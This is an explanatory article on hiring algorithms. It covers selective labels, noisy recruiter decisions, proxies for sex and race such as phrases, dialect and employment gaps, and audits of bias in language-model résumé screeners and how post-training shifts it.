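Missing data on rejected applicants can make an accuracy claim almost meaningless. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and hires 100 people, and a vendor's model correctly classifies 90 of them as good or poor performers. The vendor can advertise 90% accuracy, but nobody knows how the other 900 applicants would have performed. The model's accuracy across all applicants could be anywhere from 9%, if it is wrong about all 900, to 99%, if it is right about all of them. The advertised figure covers only people the recruiters had already approved, but the employer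 wants to use the model on everyone who applies.

Gathering more data of the same kind does not solve this. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a deliberately simple case in which a model accepts only people with a certain characteristic, and all of them turn out well. Retraining on those people pushes the weight on that characteristic to its maximum, and the data never include anyone who could prove the model wrong.

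The study *Hiring as Exploration* shows how a developer has to deal with the gap in practice. Of the 88,666 applications in its data, only 4,892 led to an interview, so for the rest nobody knows whether an interview would have led to a job. The researchers describe three ways to define the label:

- The model can predict the recruiter's decision to interview. Every applicant then has a label, but the model copies the recruiter.
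- It can predict who was hired and count everyone who never had an interview as a failure. This treats a rejection as proof that the applicant was poor.
- It can learn only from applicants who had an interview. The recruiter's rejections no longer count as failures, but the model has to extrapolate to people unlike those it learned from.

The researchers chose to learn only from interviewed applicants because the other methods don't separate a recruiter's decision from the quality of that decision. They cite earlier theoretical work that found those methods more biased against racial minorities.

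The firm would have hired an estimated 32% of the applicants the standard model selected, compared with 10% of those recruiters selected. The 32% figure relies mostly on inference, with missing outcomes estimated from those of interviewed applicants with similar records. This is valid only if the recruiters had no useful information that the data lacked. That assumption is plausible at this firm, where recruiters never met the applicants and software had reduced each application to standard fields. It would be much less plausible where the earlier decision followed a conversation.

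Data on past hires can mislead in either direction when recruiters have information that the data lacks. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* points out that no dataset captures what happens in an interview, so a model trained only on the women who were hired may understate women's performance. This could happen if managers demanded an impressive interview from men but hired women on their résumés alone.

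*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) describes how bias in past hiring can lead a model to favor the group that was discriminated against. A manager who is biased against Black applicants hires them only if they meet a higher standard, so the Black employees in the data perform better than white employees with the same recorded features. A model trained to predict productivity from this data gives Black applicants higher scores, and it selects more of them the more biased the manager was.

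To see the size of this reversal in the 40% and 25% example, suppose men and women have the same bell curve of ability, which the manager can see but the data do not record. The manager hires the top 40% of men and the top 25% of women, so the hired men average 0.97 standard deviations above the applicant mean and the hired women 1.27. A model trained on the hiring decisions penalises women, while a model trained on the hires' true performance favours them. Both models are wrong, because the male and female applicants were equally able.

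### Biased ratings

The reversal depends on an unbiased measure of performance. If managers rate women 0.3 standard deviations too low, the hired women's advantage disappears from the data. If the bias is larger, a model trained on the ratings will penalise women, even though the hired women were better than the hired men.

There is some evidence that managers do this. *Hiring as Exploration* cites research by Benson and colleagues, who found that managers wrongly judged women to have less "potential" within the firm. A rating of potential is a forecast, and probably leaves more room for prejudice than a count of completed tasks. An employer hoping to hire future leaders might also want to use this kind of rating.

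Interview results have a similar weakness. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues report evidence from a field experiment that human recruiters' assessments had several cognitive biases that the assessments of the AI they studied did not. Such errors do the most damage to training data when they consistently affect the same group, and might even help if they are random.

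### How noise can help a model learn

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020), the economist Bo Cowgill argues more optimistically that a model can learn to overcome human bias if the human decisions it learns from were inconsistent enough, but that otherwise it will codify the bias or make it worse.

In his theory, a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. The stronger candidate would pass the interview with probability p₁, and the weaker with a lower probability p₀. The recruiter is biased towards the weaker candidate, but random influences such as mood or the weather sometimes outweigh the bias, so the stronger candidate gets the interview in a share q of cases, where q is at most half. A developer then trains a model to predict who received an offer, counting everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure.

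The model learns that the stronger type succeeds at a rate of q × p₁ and the weaker type at (1 − q) × p₀. It then always picks the type with the higher rate, so it chooses the stronger candidate only if q is greater than p₀ / (p₀ + p₁). The table shows the case where the stronger candidate would pass 60% of interviews and the weaker 30%, which puts the threshold at one third.

| How often the recruiter picks the stronger candidate | Recorded passes per 100 choices: stronger | Recorded passes per 100 choices: weaker | The model always picks | Pass rate with the recruiter | Pass rate with the model |
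|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 30 | Weaker | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 12 | 24 | Weaker | 36% | 30% |
| 30% | 18 | 21 | Weaker | 39% | 30% |
| 40% | 24 | 18 | Stronger | 42% | 60% |

If a recruiter's decisions contain no random variation, a model trained on them copies the recruiter exactly. With a little variation, the model does worse than the recruiter because it removes the accidents that let some strong candidates through. Once the variation exceeds a threshold, those accidents act as a small experiment, and the model applies the result more consistently than the recruiter did.

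Even then, the correction is incomplete. In the last row, the model rates the stronger candidate only a third higher than the weaker one, although the stronger candidate's true pass rate is twice as high. Cowgill shows that the remaining bias disappears only if recruiters picked at random.

The theory also implies that a close fit to past decisions is a warning sign, because models fit best where the humans were consistent. By this reasoning, the 90–95% correlation at St George's should have worried the school.

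The threshold depends on how much better the rejected candidates are. If they are far better, a little noise is enough to reveal the mistake. If both candidates are equally good, the threshold is one half, and any preference keeps the recruiter below it. The men and women in the 40% and 25% example are equally good, so a model trained with this label would copy the bias.

Much of the difficulty comes from counting people who were never interviewed as failures. If the employer had recorded who was interviewed, the developer could compare pass rates among only those people, 60% against 30%. In Cowgill's setting, any amount of noise would then be enough, given sufficient records.

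Biased grading is harder to overcome. Cowgill extends the theory to interviewers who undervalue the stronger candidate's successes, and finds that if they undervalue them enough, the model can only entrench the bias, no matter how noisy the selection was. In the example above, this happens when interviewers record fewer than half of the stronger candidate's successes.

### Cowgill's field experiment

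Cowgill tested a hiring model at a large company recruiting software engineers for one location. The company had trained it on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years, using the words on each résumé and details of the applicant's education and work. The label was whether the applicant had received an offer, with no correction for who had been interviewed, so the model could easily have copied the recruiters' decisions.

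The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company randomly assigned each of these 800, with equal probability, to either an automatic interview or the usual human screening. Everyone the model had scored lower also went to the human screeners. Neither the candidates nor their interviewers knew about the experiment.

Human screeners chose about half of the model's candidates anyway. The automatic interviews added another 30%, whom the screeners would have rejected, most often for lack of qualifications. About a fifth had withdrawn. Because candidates were assigned by coin toss, Cowgill could isolate the results of those whom only the model had approved.

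Cowgill reports that candidates whom the model chose but the screeners did not passed the interview 37% of the time. They were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than candidates whom both chose. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and those who joined were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted. The gains came from less conventional candidates, including women, members of racial minorities, people without a referral and graduates of less prestigious colleges.

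This is good evidence that the screeners were rejecting capable people, and interviewing some of those people avoids the usual problem of selective labels. However, the experiment covered only the 2% of applicants whom the model scored highest. Humans screened everyone else as usual, so the experiment could not show whom the model would have rejected if the company had relied on it alone.

The paper is also an unfinished draft. The comparison figures that should accompany the 37% are blank, and it is unclear whether the 14% is a relative difference or percentage points. Cowgill writes that the largest gains came from candidates whom recruiters had judged inconsistently, as his theory predicts, but the section on the role of noise is only a heading. The experiment gives stronger support to the claim that a model can beat biased recruiters than to his explanation of why.

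### When past decisions are noisy enough

Hurried human screening probably produces noisy decisions. *Hiring as Exploration* cites a study in which recruiters of software engineers spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. At the firm that supplied the paper's own data, applications went to recruiters at random, and a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. The recruiters' preferences were almost unrelated to who was eventually hired.

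Yet strict and lenient recruiters there seemed to rank applicants in a similar order. Lenient recruiters let in people just below the usual cut-off, which provides evidence about them, but applicants every recruiter ranks near the bottom will rarely get through.

That may partly explain why noise did not protect everyone. In a simulation of the researchers' standard model, Black and Hispanic people made up 4.2% of those selected for interview, down from 9.4% under the recruiters, while the share of women rose. The data cannot show how much of the fall came from bias in the hiring decisions that the model learned from. Cowgill himself suggests that recruiters may treat a college major or a grade average inconsistently enough for a model to correct their mistakes, while bias over race or sex may be too consistent for a model to correct.

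Jobs that involve more personal judgement are harder to classify. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), by Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, reports on 36,880 applications to jobs for new graduates and models discrimination as increasing with the subjective share of the decision. Subjective decisions also leave more room for inconsistency, so these jobs may have both the bias that a model needs to correct and the noise that would allow the model to correct it.

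The condition is least likely to hold where past decisions followed a fixed rule. If a filter rejected everyone with an employment gap of more than six months, the records contain no successful hires with such a gap, so a model cannot learn from them that the rule was wrong. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (2019), Cowgill warns that experts may also be too consistent to provide good training data. Software is more consistent still, so an employer that replaces its recruiters with a model also removes the noise in their decisions that a later model could learn from.

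Before building a screening model, an employer can estimate the noise in its recruiters' decisions. Cowgill recommends a "noise audit", which here would mean asking several recruiters to judge the same applications independently. The employer should count disagreements separately for each group of applicants, because recruiters who often disagree about degree subjects may all reject the same applicants with foreign names. If they do, the past records contain almost no evidence about how those applicants would perform, and the employer can get that evidence only by interviewing and hiring some of them.

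## Deciding which information the agent may use

The employer also has to decide which parts of an application the screening agent may read. An obvious first step is to delete names, sex and race. This stops the software from marking down a name directly, but the rest of the application usually contains enough proxy features for a model to still treat men and women differently. The St George's program discriminated by race through proxies.

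### Inferring sex from a phrase

Suppose a fifth of the applicants for a job are women, and a phrase such as "netball captain" appears on 30% of women's résumés and 2% of men's. Among 1,000 applicants, 60 of the 200 women and 16 of the 800 men use it. An applicant who uses the phrase is therefore a woman with probability

0.2 × 0.30 / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.060 / 0.076 ≈ 0.79.

The absence of the phrase is much less informative. Of the 924 applicants who don't use it, 15% are women, only slightly below the 20% in the whole pool.

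A model can penalise applicants for mentioning netball without having any variable for sex. In the earlier example, the employer hired 40% of men and 25% of women, so it hired 28% of the people who mentioned netball and 38% of everyone else. A model trained on those decisions will lower the score of anyone who mentions netball by nearly ten points. That penalty also falls on the 16 men who mention it, but not on the 140 women who don't.

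Few single phrases are this revealing, but weak signals add up. If a detail, such as a choice of verb, appears on 60% of women's résumés and 30% of men's, finding it raises the probability that an applicant is a woman from 20% to 33%. Five such details raise that probability to 89%, because each one doubles the odds, taking them from 1:4 to 8:1.

Most résumés contain only some of the details. In a pool with equal numbers of men and women, the best guess of an applicant's sex is right 65% of the time with one detail, 76% with five, and 84% with ten. These figures assume that the details occur independently within each sex. If two verbs usually appear together, the second adds little information. But a model can use all of the hundreds of words in a résumé.

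### What redaction removes

Redaction can go much further than deleting a name. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) considers removing names and email addresses, then words like "salesman" and "waitress", and then any other feature that predicts gender. Another method alters embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text, by removing the directions that correspond to gender.

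*Bias in Bios* (2019) tested the simpler kind of redaction on hundreds of thousands of online biographies. The researchers trained models to identify a person's occupation from versions with and without explicit gender words, then compared the shares of women and men classified correctly in each occupation. Removing the gender words narrowed the differences and kept overall accuracy about the same. The remaining differences still followed each occupation's existing gender imbalance.

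A minority can make up an even smaller share of search results if the search recognises its members less often than others. Suppose 10% of surgeons are women, and a recruiter's search recognises 60% of the female surgeons and 75% of the male ones. Women will then make up about 8% of the surgeons it finds.

People can also infer sex from a redacted résumé. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that employers may do so from signals such as the way an applicant writes. It also cites a finding that women who used less feminine language in cover letters were less likely to be hired for male-dominated jobs. Advising women to write more like men may therefore not help them.

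### When a language model writes the résumé

Applicants increasingly have a language model write their résumés, which can add signals of sex that the applicant never chose. *Automating inequality?*, a study by researchers at Bocconi University, appeared in the journal PNAS on 16 November 2026. According to Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 wrote 35,280 résumés for the study, 360 for each of 98 occupations in the American labour market. The researchers varied only the applicant's sex, then had models score the résumés and recommend pay.

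The models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. The researchers then deleted names, pronouns and other direct references to sex. A separate program trained to guess from the remaining text whether a résumé was for a man or a woman was right 81% of the time.

Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) cautions that this accuracy applies to résumés that a model wrote after learning the applicant's sex. Résumés that people write themselves may reveal more or less. The program's identification of women would also be less reliable where women are scarce. If it were right 81% of the time for each sex and a fifth of applicants were women, about half of the people it labelled as women would be men. Even so, its label would raise the probability that an applicant was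 a woman from 20% to 52%, which is more than enough for a screening model to use.

A screening system can look fair on average and still be unfair within individual occupations. Across all occupations, the average difference between men's and women's screening scores was close to zero, but women scored about 2.7% lower in occupations where they hold no more than 10% of jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. In a simulated first round of selection, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely to advance. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School said in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that this variation could explain why earlier studies contradicted one another.

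An earlier version of the work had a different result. The abstract *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reported that models discriminated against women, most strongly in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations, and did not mention an advantage for women elsewhere. The public part of the registration that Elass (2024) filed before the experiment lists sex differences in CVs and in screening rates as the main outcomes, but doesn't predict that the gap would change direction between occupations. The reversal is plausible, but it would be more convincing if another team found it too.

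Bias entered in two ways, and redacting a candidate's sex could prevent only the first. Models gave the same document different scores when the researchers changed only the stated sex. Models had also chosen different wording for men and women, which affected the scores and remains after the stated sex is removed. Antipov reports that more detailed information about education and experience made the résumés less stereotyped, but the bias in evaluation persisted. Asking the models to be neutral changed almost nothing, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to SMC España.

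Some differences between groups remain after redaction because they lie in facts a screener needs, such as years of experience. A study in *Nature*, which Stanford (2025) summarises, found that ChatGPT portrayed hypothetical women as younger and less experienced than men when it wrote their résumés. It also rated older men more highly, even when it started from the same information. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* reports that the researchers generated almost 17,300 résumés for each sex across 54 occupations. If a writing assistant has understated an applicant's experience, only the applicant can correct the mistake.

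### Names compared with descriptions

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, measured how much of a gap in estimated salary comes from the name and how much from the description. They took 2,484 anonymised résumés from a public dataset and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name and title, pronouns, a clause about affiliations and languages, and descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five language models estimated a salary for every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert.

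The male version had the higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. This is in line with the Bocconi study, where models recommended an average of 1.6% less for women when told the applicant's sex.

To separate the causes, the researchers varied the identity header (name, title and pronouns) independently of the descriptions on 300 résumés, using four models. Descriptions written for men raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role. A male header raised it in only four of the eight when the descriptions were identical. Where the header had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, so deleting it would leave between two fifths and two thirds. In the other cases, deleting it might do little.

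These proportions depend on how strongly the experimenters worded the descriptions, which came from lists that a language model generated and no human raters checked. If real résumés use milder language, the name will account for more of the gap. The models also included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, which are now old, and they estimated salaries rather than deciding whom to interview.

In a check on 504 profile versions, four models given the full profile identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants as intended in at least 98.5% of answers. They identified white applicants as intended in only 8%, mostly because they left the race undetermined. An employer that removes names but keeps affiliations may therefore still reveal the race of some minority applicants, while giving little indication that other applicants are white.

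### Dialect in side-by-side comparisons

An applicant's dialect can serve as a proxy feature even when the content of their writing is the same. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets that expressed the same intent, one in African-American Vernacular English and the other in Standard American English. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness.

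The models rated the African-American versions of the tweets more negatively, and the difference grew when the models received both versions together instead of one at a time. It grew again when the prompt named the dialects. A recruitment screener can score each application separately or compare applicants directly, and direct comparison may give dialect more weight.

The size of the effect in recruitment is uncertain. The two tweets in each pair were nearly the same apart from dialect, so comparing them directly drew attention to that difference, whereas real applicants differ in many ways. People also tend to write résumés in standard English, so the risk is probably greater in chat messages and transcripts of spoken interviews.

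Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training models to give both tweets in a pair the same score, using the standard version's score as the correct answer. This reduced the average difference on some traits when models rated tweets separately, but it did not consistently reduce the bias in side-by-side comparisons. An employer that tests its screener on single applications and then uses it to rank a list could miss much of the bias.

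### Filters on employment gaps

A simple screening rule can use a proxy for sex even when no model is involved. The *Hidden Workers* survey found that employers commonly set a six-month limit on employment gaps. This limit applies equally to everyone and doesn't refer to sex, so redacting applicants' sex has no effect on it.

Suppose 15% of qualified women and 5% of qualified men have such a gap. From 1,000 of each, the filter rejects 150 women and 50 men. The pass rates are 85% and 95%, so the impact ratio is 0.89, above the four-fifths threshold. Yet women are three times as likely as men to be rejected and make up three quarters of those the filter removes. The ratio stays high despite this disparity because it compares pass rates, and most people of both sexes pass.

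There is little newer evidence on gap filters. In Onrec's *AI CV screening risks keeping women out of the workplace* (2026), Sheila Flavell of the technology company FDM Group warns that AI screening could disadvantage women returning from career breaks. The article cites a CV-Library survey of nearly 500 recruiters, 21% of whom said they used AI specifically to screen CVs. Neither the warning nor the survey shows how many employers now reject people for gaps, or how many women this excludes. A language model could also penalise a gap without an explicit rule, and those rejections would be harder to count.

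Redaction can make a gap in an applicant's work history look worse. "Maternity leave" reveals the applicant's sex, so a thorough redactor deletes it, which leaves the gap unexplained. Replacing the dates with the total years of relevant work would be better. The office manager from the earlier example would then appear with nine years of experience, and the eight months she spent nursing a parent would not count against her. If the employer worries that her skills have faded, it can test them.

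### Separating a qualification from a proxy

Some features predict job performance only because they correlate with a protected trait such as sex, while others predict it independently of that trait. To distinguish them, an employer can check whether a feature still predicts performance among people of the same sex.

In the netball example, the employer hired people who used the phrase at a rate almost ten percentage points lower than people who didn't. But it hired 25% of women and 40% of men, whether or not they used the phrase. The whole difference comes from sex, and the phrase adds no predictive value once sex is known.

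For a feature that people either have or lack, and whose effect is the same for both sexes, the apparent effect splits into two parts:

apparent effect = β + γδ.

Here β is the feature's effect among people of the same sex, γ is the difference in outcomes between women and men with the same value of the feature, and δ is the share of women among people with the feature minus the share among people without it. For the phrase, β is 0, γ is −0.15 and δ is 0.79 − 0.15 = 0.64, which gives the drop of nearly ten points.

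Many features predict hiring partly on their own and partly through their link with sex. Suppose five years of unbroken employment raises an applicant's chance of being hired by 6 percentage points within each sex, and women are 15% of those who have it but 30% of those who don't. With the same γ of −0.15, the apparent effect is 0.06 + (−0.15 × −0.15), or about 8.3 points. More than a quarter of this comes from the link with sex. If the developer includes sex when training the model, the feature gets a weight of 6 points instead of 8.3. The developer can then give every applicant the same value for sex when the model scores them, so that this input doesn't affect the ranking.

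PopResume, a 2026 project by Yu and colleagues that Keita and colleagues cite, similarly distinguishes disparities that come through qualifications from those that come through demographic proxies.

A serious weakness of this method is that it relies on the label. Suppose managers underrate mothers, and mothers are more likely to have employment gaps. Gaps will then predict low ratings among women as well as across the workforce, so they will look like a genuine sign of poor performance. The employer would need a fairer measure of performance, or a reason specific to the job, before trusting the result. A feature that passes the check for sex could still be a proxy for race or disability.

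### Limiting proxy power

An employer can instead set a cap on proxy power, meaning how well a feature predicts a protected trait, and exclude any feature that exceeds it. One measure of proxy power is correlation, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one. In the pool where a fifth of applicants are women, the netball phrase has a correlation of 0.42 with being a woman, so a cap of 0.35 would exclude it.

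The same cap would keep every weaker detail that appears on 60% of women's résumés and 30% of men's, because each has a correlation of only 0.25. Ten of them together could still identify an applicant's sex 84% of the time in an evenly split pool. A cap should therefore apply to the whole set of features as well as to each one. The employer can check the set as the Bocconi researchers did, by training a separate model to predict sex from the screener's inputs.

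A strict cap on proxy power can also remove real qualifications. Most nurses are women, so a nursing licence predicts sex well in a mixed pool of applicants, but a hospital can't hire unlicensed nurses. A more sensible rule is to weigh proxy power against β, the value the feature has within each group. The employer should first remove features with high proxy power and little value. If a feature has a lot of both, the employer should give a specific justification for using it and look for a more direct measure of the same skill.

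A rule about which information the agent may use is hard to apply to a language model, which reads free text instead of a list of features. The employer can first extract the relevant facts, such as licences, skills and years of experience, and show the model only those. This removes most differences in writing style, but it also removes evidence of how well a person writes, which matters for some jobs. The employer also needs to check the extraction program, since it may recognise unfamiliar qualifications less reliably.

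Removing a proxy corrects less of the bias than the separate cut-offs that Rambachan and colleagues propose. But it is more practical for most employers because they don't need to know the size of the bias or treat groups differently.

### The cost of removing a feature

Removing a feature reduces validity only if the feature contains information about the job that the remaining ones lack. Suppose two uncorrelated features correlate with merit at 0.4 and 0.3. Together they produce a score that correlates with merit at 0.5, since √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. If merit and scores follow a bell curve and the employer selects the top tenth, those selected average 0.88 standard deviations above the mean in merit. Without the second feature, the average drops to 0.70, and the employer loses a fifth of the benefit of screening.

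That would be a substantial loss, and an employer might reasonably keep the item even though it also reveals sex. If the second feature were the netball phrase, removing it would lose nothing. Most features fall between these extremes and partly repeat one another, so removing one usually loses less than its own correlation suggests. *Bias in Bios* found almost no loss of accuracy from deleting gender words, although its models classified occupations, which is easier than predicting who will do a job well.

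The measured drop in accuracy from removing a proxy also depends on the label. When a model is trained on biased decisions, removing a proxy makes it less accurate at predicting them, but part of that drop may come from copying the bias less closely. In the netball example, the men and women were equally qualified, so removing the phrase would make the model less accurate on the company's records but better at choosing whom to hire.

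## Using a language model to judge applications

When a recruiter asks a language model for the best candidates, the model has to weigh factors against each other, such as nine years' experience against a missing degree. If the instruction doesn't say how to weigh them, how much each factor counts depends on the model's training.

A language model is trained in two main stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, and so learns how people write about jobs and the workers who hold them. Post-training then adjusts the model using selected examples and feedback. Neither stage normally includes records of who did well in the employer's jobs.

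Most of the weight that models give to qualifications seems to come from post-training. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, had models choose one applicant from each pair. Models with only pre-training chose close to randomly, and an extra year of work experience raised an applicant's odds of selection by about 10%. In post-trained models, it raised the odds by about 69%. How a model judges applicants therefore depends heavily on examples that its developer chose for training a general-purpose assistant, most of which probably have nothing to do with hiring.

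### Recovering a model's implicit weights

An implicit weight is how much a detail of an application affects the model's judgement, even though nobody set that amount. The employer can't look these weights up, but it can estimate them by editing details and recording how the score changes.

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) tested how Gemini 2.0 Flash judges applicants at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. They chose this model partly because Malt already used it. They created 10,800 profiles of software developers, one for every possible combination of skills, experience, daily rate, reputation, education, name and several other details. They paired each profile with 16 project briefs, giving 172,800 pairs, and asked the model to rate the probability of hiring from 0 to 10.

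On real résumés, details are often correlated. For example, experienced applicants tend to charge more and have more reviews. The experiment uses a full factorial design, in which every combination of details occurs equally often, so the average difference in score between profiles with and without a detail is the effect of that detail alone.

The table shows the main effects relative to an ideal candidate, who is a man with a European name, a master's degree, a strong reputation and a perfect match to the brief.

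| Difference from the ideal candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience where the brief asks for five | −2.25 |
| No past projects or ratings on the platform | −1.2 |
| A substantially different technical skill | −0.7 |
| Only one past project | −0.56 |
| Wants remote work when the client requires attendance | −0.5 |
| A daily rate above or below the client's | −0.3 to −0.6 |
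| A bachelor's degree | −0.06 |
| A European woman's name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| An Arabic man's name | +0.001 (not significant) |

The sum of these effects accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The model therefore behaved much like a points system whose points no one had written down or agreed to.

A client might object to some of the model's scoring. A newcomer to the platform with exactly the right skill scored lower than an established freelancer with the wrong one. The model also marked people down for charging too little. Its explanations treated a low rate as a possible sign of inexperience, but it can equally mean that someone urgently needs work. Both penalties could produce disparate impact if one group contains more newcomers or tends to charge less. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because its design deliberately removes any link between such details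 and the applicant's group.

The near-zero averages for names also hid differences in how much the model deducted for the same shortcoming. An Arabic name lowered the score of an otherwise perfect candidate by 0.026 points. The model deducted 0.071 points less for a lack of experience when the candidate had an Arabic name, which turned the name penalty into an advantage of 0.045 points. It deducted 0.068 points more for having no reputation on the platform, which raised the name penalty to 0.094 points. For women, it deducted less for having only a bachelor's degree or too little experience, and more for undercharging. These differences are small compared with the 1.3-point standard deviation of all scores, so they would mostly affect choices between candidates who were otherwise nearly equal.

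Names mattered more in two follow-up experiments. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the test with applications from search-engine content writers, women's names significantly lowered the average score. When the model ranked three developers instead of scoring them separately, gender, ethnicity and education all had more influence. The researchers suggest that such details act as tie-breakers between similar candidates. The exact numbers apply to one older model, prompted in French, but an employer could use the same method to test its own screener.

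### A change of direction

The first audits of language models mostly found that the models favoured the same groups that human employers had favoured. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used embedding models to match résumés to jobs. According to a later summary, the models favoured white names and disadvantaged Black men's names most.

In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) had five models write more than two million emails telling applicants the outcome of their application. The instruction gave a first name, and sometimes a job and a general level of qualification, but did not specify whether to accept or reject the applicant. In most settings, men with Hispanic names had the lowest acceptance rate. The gap between the most and least accepted groups ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The order of the other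 groups changed with the wording and the stated qualifications.

Newer models often favour the opposite groups. Gao and colleagues created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 entry-level American job postings. The applicants in each pair differed only in whether their name was distinctively white or Black. Each of 14 models, released by eight developers between May 2023 and April 2026, judged all 24,024 pairs.

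Only the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, significantly favoured white names, by 2.12 points. Nine of the other thirteen favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of these results could be due to chance given how many models the researchers tested. The remaining four showed no significant gap.

The results for sex followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5 advanced men 1.92 points more often than women. Ten of the twelve newer models with complete data favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no significant gap.

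Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in post-training, which is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. The older generation also consists of a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its bias depended on the task. In the earlier email experiment, it accepted women about 2.3 percentage points more often than men, judging by An and colleagues' acceptance rates. That experiment included several jobs strongly associated with one sex, and may have used a different version of the model. Still, the claim that models moved from favouring men to favouring women is weaker than the claim about race.

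Release date is also a poor predictor of an individual model's bias. Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, had the largest gap in favour of Black names. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model from the same developer, came out four months later and had no significant gap.

A callback gap is a net figure, so it can hide many decisions that changed in opposite directions. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. With a gap of 3.01 points, about 2,180 of those decisions favoured the Black name and about 1,460 favoured the white one. Most of these differences cancel out in the gap, but an applicant who loses an interview because of a name is not helped by another applicant's gain. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes a similar effect in résumé summaries as "symmetric instability", in which identical content is evaluated differently under another name but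 no group is consistently disadvantaged.

### What post-training adds

The strongest evidence about the cause comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues. They generated applicants for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of American employment, using official data on the skills, education and experience that each occupation requires. Every résumé stated the applicant's sex, race and disability status. Each of 29 models made 70,800 choices between two applicants with different qualifications, and the researchers used a regression to separate the effect of each trait from that of the qualifications.

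In the 20 post-trained models, women had 13% higher odds of winning than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates had 8% higher odds than white ones. Disabled candidates had 6% lower odds than those who reported no disability. Differences in odds can sound larger than they are. In 100 comparisons between otherwise equal applicants, a woman would beat a man about 53 times, and a disabled applicant would beat one who reported no disability about 48 times.

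The models' advantage for women was equivalent to less than three months of work experience, and their disability penalty to about six weeks. Wang and colleagues compare the advantage to an extra year of education, but the models gave a year of education much less weight than a year of work.

To isolate the effect of post-training, the researchers compared ten post-trained models with versions that had received only pre-training. The table's first two results columns convert the researchers' estimates into odds. The last two divide each estimate by the weight the same models gave to a year of work experience.

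| Comparison | Odds, pre-training only | Odds, post-trained | In work experience, pre-training only | In work experience, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | +2.6% | +13.5% | +3.3 months | +3.8 months |
| Black and white candidates | +1.9% | +10.1% | +2.4 months | +2.9 months |
| Disabled and non-disabled candidates | −3.4% | −8.3% | −4.4 months | −2.6 months |

Post-training greatly increased the effect of every trait on the odds, as the paper's title states, but it also made the models respond about three to five times as strongly to qualifications. Relative to each of the five qualifications in the study, including experience, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only modestly, and the disability penalty shrank.

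After post-training, a disabled applicant loses more often to an equally qualified rival but needs less extra experience to make up for it. The first measure describes the unequal treatment, but which measure matters depends on the question. A model with only pre-training discriminates less by the first measure mainly because it chooses almost at random, which makes it useless as a screener.

The comparison is still good evidence that post-training caused the shift towards women and Black candidates, because the two models in a pair have nearly everything else in common. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found a smaller shift in the same direction, with post-trained models 1.1% to 1.5% more likely than their pre-trained versions to call back Black and female applicants. The post-trained models also shifted against older applicants. One unusual model accounted for more than half of the shift towards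 women. Neither study identifies which step of post-training was responsible.

Compared with people, the models look favourable to Black candidates and much less biased against disabled ones. Wang and colleagues take their human figures from a review of 169 field experiments, in which employers responded positively to Black applicants 32% less often and to disabled applicants 41% less often than to comparable others. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from separate applications to real employers, while the models had to choose between two people whose traits were stated explicitly. The human benchmark for race also varies a lot. In the large American experiment by Kline and his co-authors, the contact rate for Black names was only about 8% lower than for white ones.

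### The disability penalty

It is puzzling that post-training would help women and Black candidates but leave disabled candidates at a disadvantage, since developers presumably want their models to treat all three groups fairly. Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the data and in the models' internal workings.

The study could examine training data only for Olmo 3, the one model family it covered whose training data is fully open. It used language models to classify 110,295 post-training examples about safety. Disability came up in 4.6% of them, close to race at 5.1% and gender at 5.8%. The difference was greater in examples about how people perceive or treat a group, where disability appeared 33% less often than race and 22% less often than gender. In examples that argued for a group's equal standing, it appeared 40% less often than race and 34% less often than gender.

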